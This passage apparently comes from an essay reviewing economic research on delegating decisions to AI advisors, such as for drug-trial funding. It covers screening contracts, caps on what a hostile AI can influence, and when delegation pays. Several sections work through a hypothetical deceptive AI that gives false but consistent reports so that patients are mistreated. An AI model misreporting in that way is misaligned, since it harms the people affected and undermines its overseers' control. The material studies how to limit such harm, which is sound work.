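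A menu of contracts that differ only in the length of a grace period achieves both. Suppose each forecast takes $2,000 worth of the advisor's time, and the funder would run no trials without advice.

1. The advisor chooses a number of trials during which the funder cannot dismiss it.
2. The funder follows the advisor's forecasts and keeps track of how much it gains by doing so.
3. For each trial, it pays the advisor $2,000 plus a small share, say 0.2%, of the difference between its gain on that trial and $2,000. This comes to $2,996 for a trial that runs and succeeds, and $996 for one that runs and fails.
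4. After the grace period, the funder dismisses the advisor as soon as the average gain is $2,000 a trial or less.

The payments are never negative, so the contract works with an advisor that cannot pay fines. The small share gives an informed advisor a reason to be honest. The advisor chooses the grace period because it knows how long early bad luck could last.

An uninformed advisor may accept the contract and may even get through the grace period by luck. From then on, the funder dismisses the advisor if the funder's total gain doesn't stay above the advisor's cost, so the total can fall below that cost by at most one trial's loss. Losses during the grace period don't count in the long run, because Olszewski and Peski first consider parties that care only about the average over an endless series of trials.

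Those early losses do matter to a real funder. Suppose every drug has only a 1/4 chance of success, and an uninformed advisor recommends them all during a grace period of 20 trials. The funder loses an average of $250,000 a trial, or $5 million in total, and pays the advisor about $30,000. The losses average about $500 a trial over 10,000 trials, but $100,000 a trial over 50. The menu also offers grace periods of every length, so a funder would have to set a maximum, and some informed but unlucky advisors would then lose their contracts.

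Olszewski and Peski prove that if the parties discount future money at any fixed rate, no menu fully achieves both goals. A single trial shows why. An advisor with a small share risks little by recommending a bad trial, and the funder bears nearly the whole loss. If the share is large, an informed advisor keeps too much of the gain.

When the parties are very patient, a menu can again come close to both goals, but only if the funder can rehire an advisor it has dismissed. Suppose an advisor knows that the first of two trials is a toss-up and that, if it succeeds, the second will too. If dismissal is permanent, the funder must employ this advisor for the first trial to have it for the second. To protect itself from uninformed advisors, the funder must pay almost nothing if the first trial fails. It then has to promise about $6,000 if the trial succeeds, or the advisor would do better elsewhere.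 But an advisor that knows both trials will succeed can accept the same terms and collect $6,000 for certain, although its time is worth only $4,000. A funder that can wait for the first result and then hire an advisor for the second trial alone avoids this overpayment. Rehiring is probably easier with an AI system than with a human specialist who has moved on to other work.

The funder has a simpler option if the advisor makes a recommendation for every trial and receives its fee only when the funder follows it. Olszewski and Peski point out that a theorem proved by James Hannan in 1957 then gives the funder a possibly randomized rule for deciding when to follow the advice. In the long run, the funder does at least as well as it would have under the better of two policies, always following the advice or never following it. But such rules usually require data on what the advice would have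 earned for every trial, and the funder doesn't see this for trials it didn't run.

### Controlling what an AI can influence

Contracts of this kind work only on an advisor that responds to payment. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a form of protection that doesn't depend on payment. In its model, a principal decides which patients to treat and which patient attributes an AI may use. The principal gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for an untreated patient. It therefore treats a group only if at least half of its members need treatment.

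Suppose past data show that 40% of patients need treatment, but not which ones. Without the AI, the principal treats nobody and gets a payoff of 0. The principal then lets the AI use an attribute that 40% of patients have, and asks how the need for treatment differs between patients with and without it. The AI knows the answer. Its report must be consistent with the overall rate of 40%, but the principal has no other way to check it.

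In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The principal treats them and gains 0.4 per patient in the population. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that nobody with it needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. This report agrees with the data because it also implies that 40% of all patients need treatment (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4). The principal treats the 60% who don't have the attribute, none of whom need treatment, and loses 0.6.

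Now suppose only 1% of patients have the attribute. The AI can persuade the principal to treat that 1%, which gains or loses at most 0.01, but not the other 99%. To do that, it would have to report that at least half of the 99% need treatment. That would be at least 49.5% of all patients, and the principal knows that only 40% do.

This protection lasts as long as fewer than 20% of patients have the attribute, because half of the larger group is then more than 40% of all patients.

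| Share of patients with the attribute | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute revealed | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Just under 20% | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30% | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| 40% | −0.60 | 0.40 |

An attribute held by 30% of patients is above this limit, so a hostile AI can get the principal to treat the other 70%. Only 60% of patients don't need treatment, so the principal correctly treats at least 10% of all patients and loses at most 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

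Fudenberg and Liang call the set of best available combinations the efficient frontier. Here it consists of two straight lines. Between revealing nothing and revealing an attribute held by just under 20%, each 0.01 of possible gain adds 0.01 of possible loss. From there to the 40% attribute, each 0.01 of possible gain adds 0.02 of possible loss. The principal reaches the points on the second line by choosing at random between the two attributes. Choosing with a fair coin gives a worst case of −0.4 and a best case of 0.3. The 30% attribute offers the same possible gain with a larger possible loss.

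The right point depends on how much weight α the principal gives to the worst case. This weight can be read as the probability that the AI is hostile. The 40% attribute is worth 0.4 − α, and the attribute held by just under 20% is worth about 0.2 − 0.4α. The principal should reveal the first if α is below 1/3, the second if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing if α is above 1/2.

When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the frontier is a single line on which gains and losses grow equally, so there is no middle option. A principal with several groups of patients can also set a different limit for each. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 65% of one group and 52% of another need treatment. When α reaches 1/8, the principal should start letting the AI affect only 30% of patients in the first group. For the second group, the limit is 4% and becomes worthwhile only when α reaches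 about 0.48. The closer a group is to an even split, the more of the AI's usefulness the principal must give up for protection.

The principal can get better terms if it knows something about how much an attribute could reveal. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the principal chooses an attribute that 13.4% of patients have. It knows that the attribute might prove a patient needs treatment, and that the rate of need is at least 13.4% both among patients with the attribute and among those without it. The principal then gains 0.134 in the best case and loses only 0.098 in the worst, because some of the patients chosen in that case still need treatment. If it gives the two cases equal weight, no other choice is better.

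### From a hostile AI to an ignorant one

Fudenberg and Liang's AI knows the truth and is either wholly helpful or wholly hostile. An uninformed advisor means no harm but doesn't know the truth. The cap on damage still applies, because the cap depends only on how many patients have the attribute and on what the principal already knows. If 1% of patients have the attribute, at most 1% can be mistreated because of it.

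The advice on how much to reveal carries over less directly, because an ignorant AI usually does much less damage than a hostile one. Suppose an ignorant AI reports that the 40% of patients with the attribute are the ones who need treatment, when the attribute is unrelated to need. The principal treats that group, 40% of whom need it, and loses 0.08, compared with 0.6 in the worst case. If the principal were sure that the AI was either ignorant in this way or able to sort patients perfectly, it should reveal the 40% attribute unless the chance of ignorance was above 5/6. A principal that plans for a hostile AI would stop revealing it above 1/2. The 5/6 limit assumes that an informed AI would be as useful as possible, so a realistic limit would be lower.

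The method works poorly for the drug funder. The funder gains $500,000 from a successful trial and loses $500,000 on a failed one, so it has the same break-even point of one half. But 49.55% of all trials in the data from *DeepImagine* succeeded, so an attribute is safe only if fewer than 0.9% of trials have it. If more do, a false report could persuade the funder to run nearly all the others. The funder could use the method for a class of drugs that usually fail, where the past data rule out such a report.

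For other drugs, a funder that can bind itself in advance can directly limit how many decisions the advisor changes. This option isn't available in Fudenberg and Liang's model, where the principal always does what seems best given the AI's report and so can only control what the AI sees. The funder could, for example, let its human reviewers decide on 100 trials and allow the advisor to change at most five of those decisions. Each change costs the funder at most $500,000, either by running a trial that fails or by dropping one that would have succeeded. The advisor's changes can therefore cost it at most $2.5 million, whatever the base rate and whether the advisor is ignorant, overconfident or hostile.

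### Whether to delegate at all

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should hand a decision to an AI whose knowledge and goals are both uncertain. They consider how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its goals match the principal's, and which options it can find and use (its reach).

Handing over every possible decision requires extreme trust. If the principal and advisor share the same goals, the principal must defer completely to the advisor's expectations. Whenever it learns that the advisor expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, it must expect at least that much too. A model that is right 60% of the time when it claims 95% confidence fails this condition. If the principal's and advisor's goals may differ, the requirement is stricter: after learning what the advisor believes and wants,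 the principal must agree with the advisor about which of any two actions is better.

Delegating a narrower range of decisions requires much less of the advisor. Herrmann and colleagues describe a forecaster that gives a 60% chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and a 40% chance whenever it isn't. A principal that always puts the chance of rain at 50% can safely let this forecaster decide which bets on rain to accept, whatever the price. The two would still sometimes disagree. After a 60% forecast, a principal that knows the pattern would pay 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, but the forecaster would refuse.

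For a given kind of decision, the choice depends on comparing averages. Suppose a third of the drugs in a group of trials have a 0.8 chance of success and the rest have a 0.05 chance, so the funder's prior for each trial is 0.3. Without advice, the funder would run none of these trials.

| Advisor that decides which trials to run | Trials it runs | Funder's average gain per trial considered |
|---|---|---|
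| Informed | The third with a 0.8 chance | $100,000 |
| Informed, but earns money from trials | The same third, and a tenth of the others | $70,000 |
| Uninformed and overconfident | A third, in effect chosen at random | −$66,700 |
| Uninformed, repeats the prior | None | $0 |

If an uninformed advisor would be overconfident and an informed one would have no outside interest, the funder gains by delegating when the advisor is more than 40% likely to be informed. That threshold rises to 49% if an informed advisor would also earn money from trials. An informed advisor with a modest bias is still much better than an uninformed one with no bias.

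Payment terms also affect this calculation. If a do-no-harm contract led half of the uninformed advisors to repeat the prior, a 25% chance that the advisor was informed and unbiased would be enough, leaving aside what the funder pays for the advice. Restricting the advisor to a random tenth of the trials reduces the gains and losses by the same proportion, so these percentages don't change. But it limits how much the funder loses if it has overestimated the chance that the advisor is informed.

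An advisor can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than the principal, because it may find options the principal can't. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice faces one of three gambles, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and may decline. Bob has the same beliefs and goals, but he may also find two better gambles, worth 2.5 and 5. If each gamble is equally likely to come up, Alice gains 0.67 on average by herself and 1.9 by delegating to Bob, so she would still do better by delegating if Bob charged a fee of 1. Similarly, an AI advisor that searched the world for promising drugs could be worth more than one that only judged the applications a funder received. But an advisor with access to more options may also find worse ones, which is a serious risk if it can't distinguish them from the better ones.

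Herrmann and colleagues use a score to compare delegates, but the funder should not use it unchanged, because it can give the wrong answer when the delegate faces different options from the principal. The score adds up the losses from wrong decisions, including gains the delegate missed by declining, and subtracts the gains from good gambles the delegate accepted, so lower is better. Suppose the principal always gains 1 by acting alone. A delegate would always find gambles that gain 6, but would mistakenly decline half of them. The delegate would gain 3 on average, but its missed gains cancel its actual gains, so its score is 0. The principal's own score is −1, so by this rule it should not delegate. Comparing average payoffs directly avoids this error.

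If the funder doesn't know how likely an advisor is to be informed, it can learn from experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating each decision to delegate as an experiment, with later decisions based on how well earlier ones turned out. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning rule moved toward the best choice. They caution that trial and error is less suitable when the stakes are high. A drug funder would also learn slowly this way, because results take years and come only from the trials it runs.
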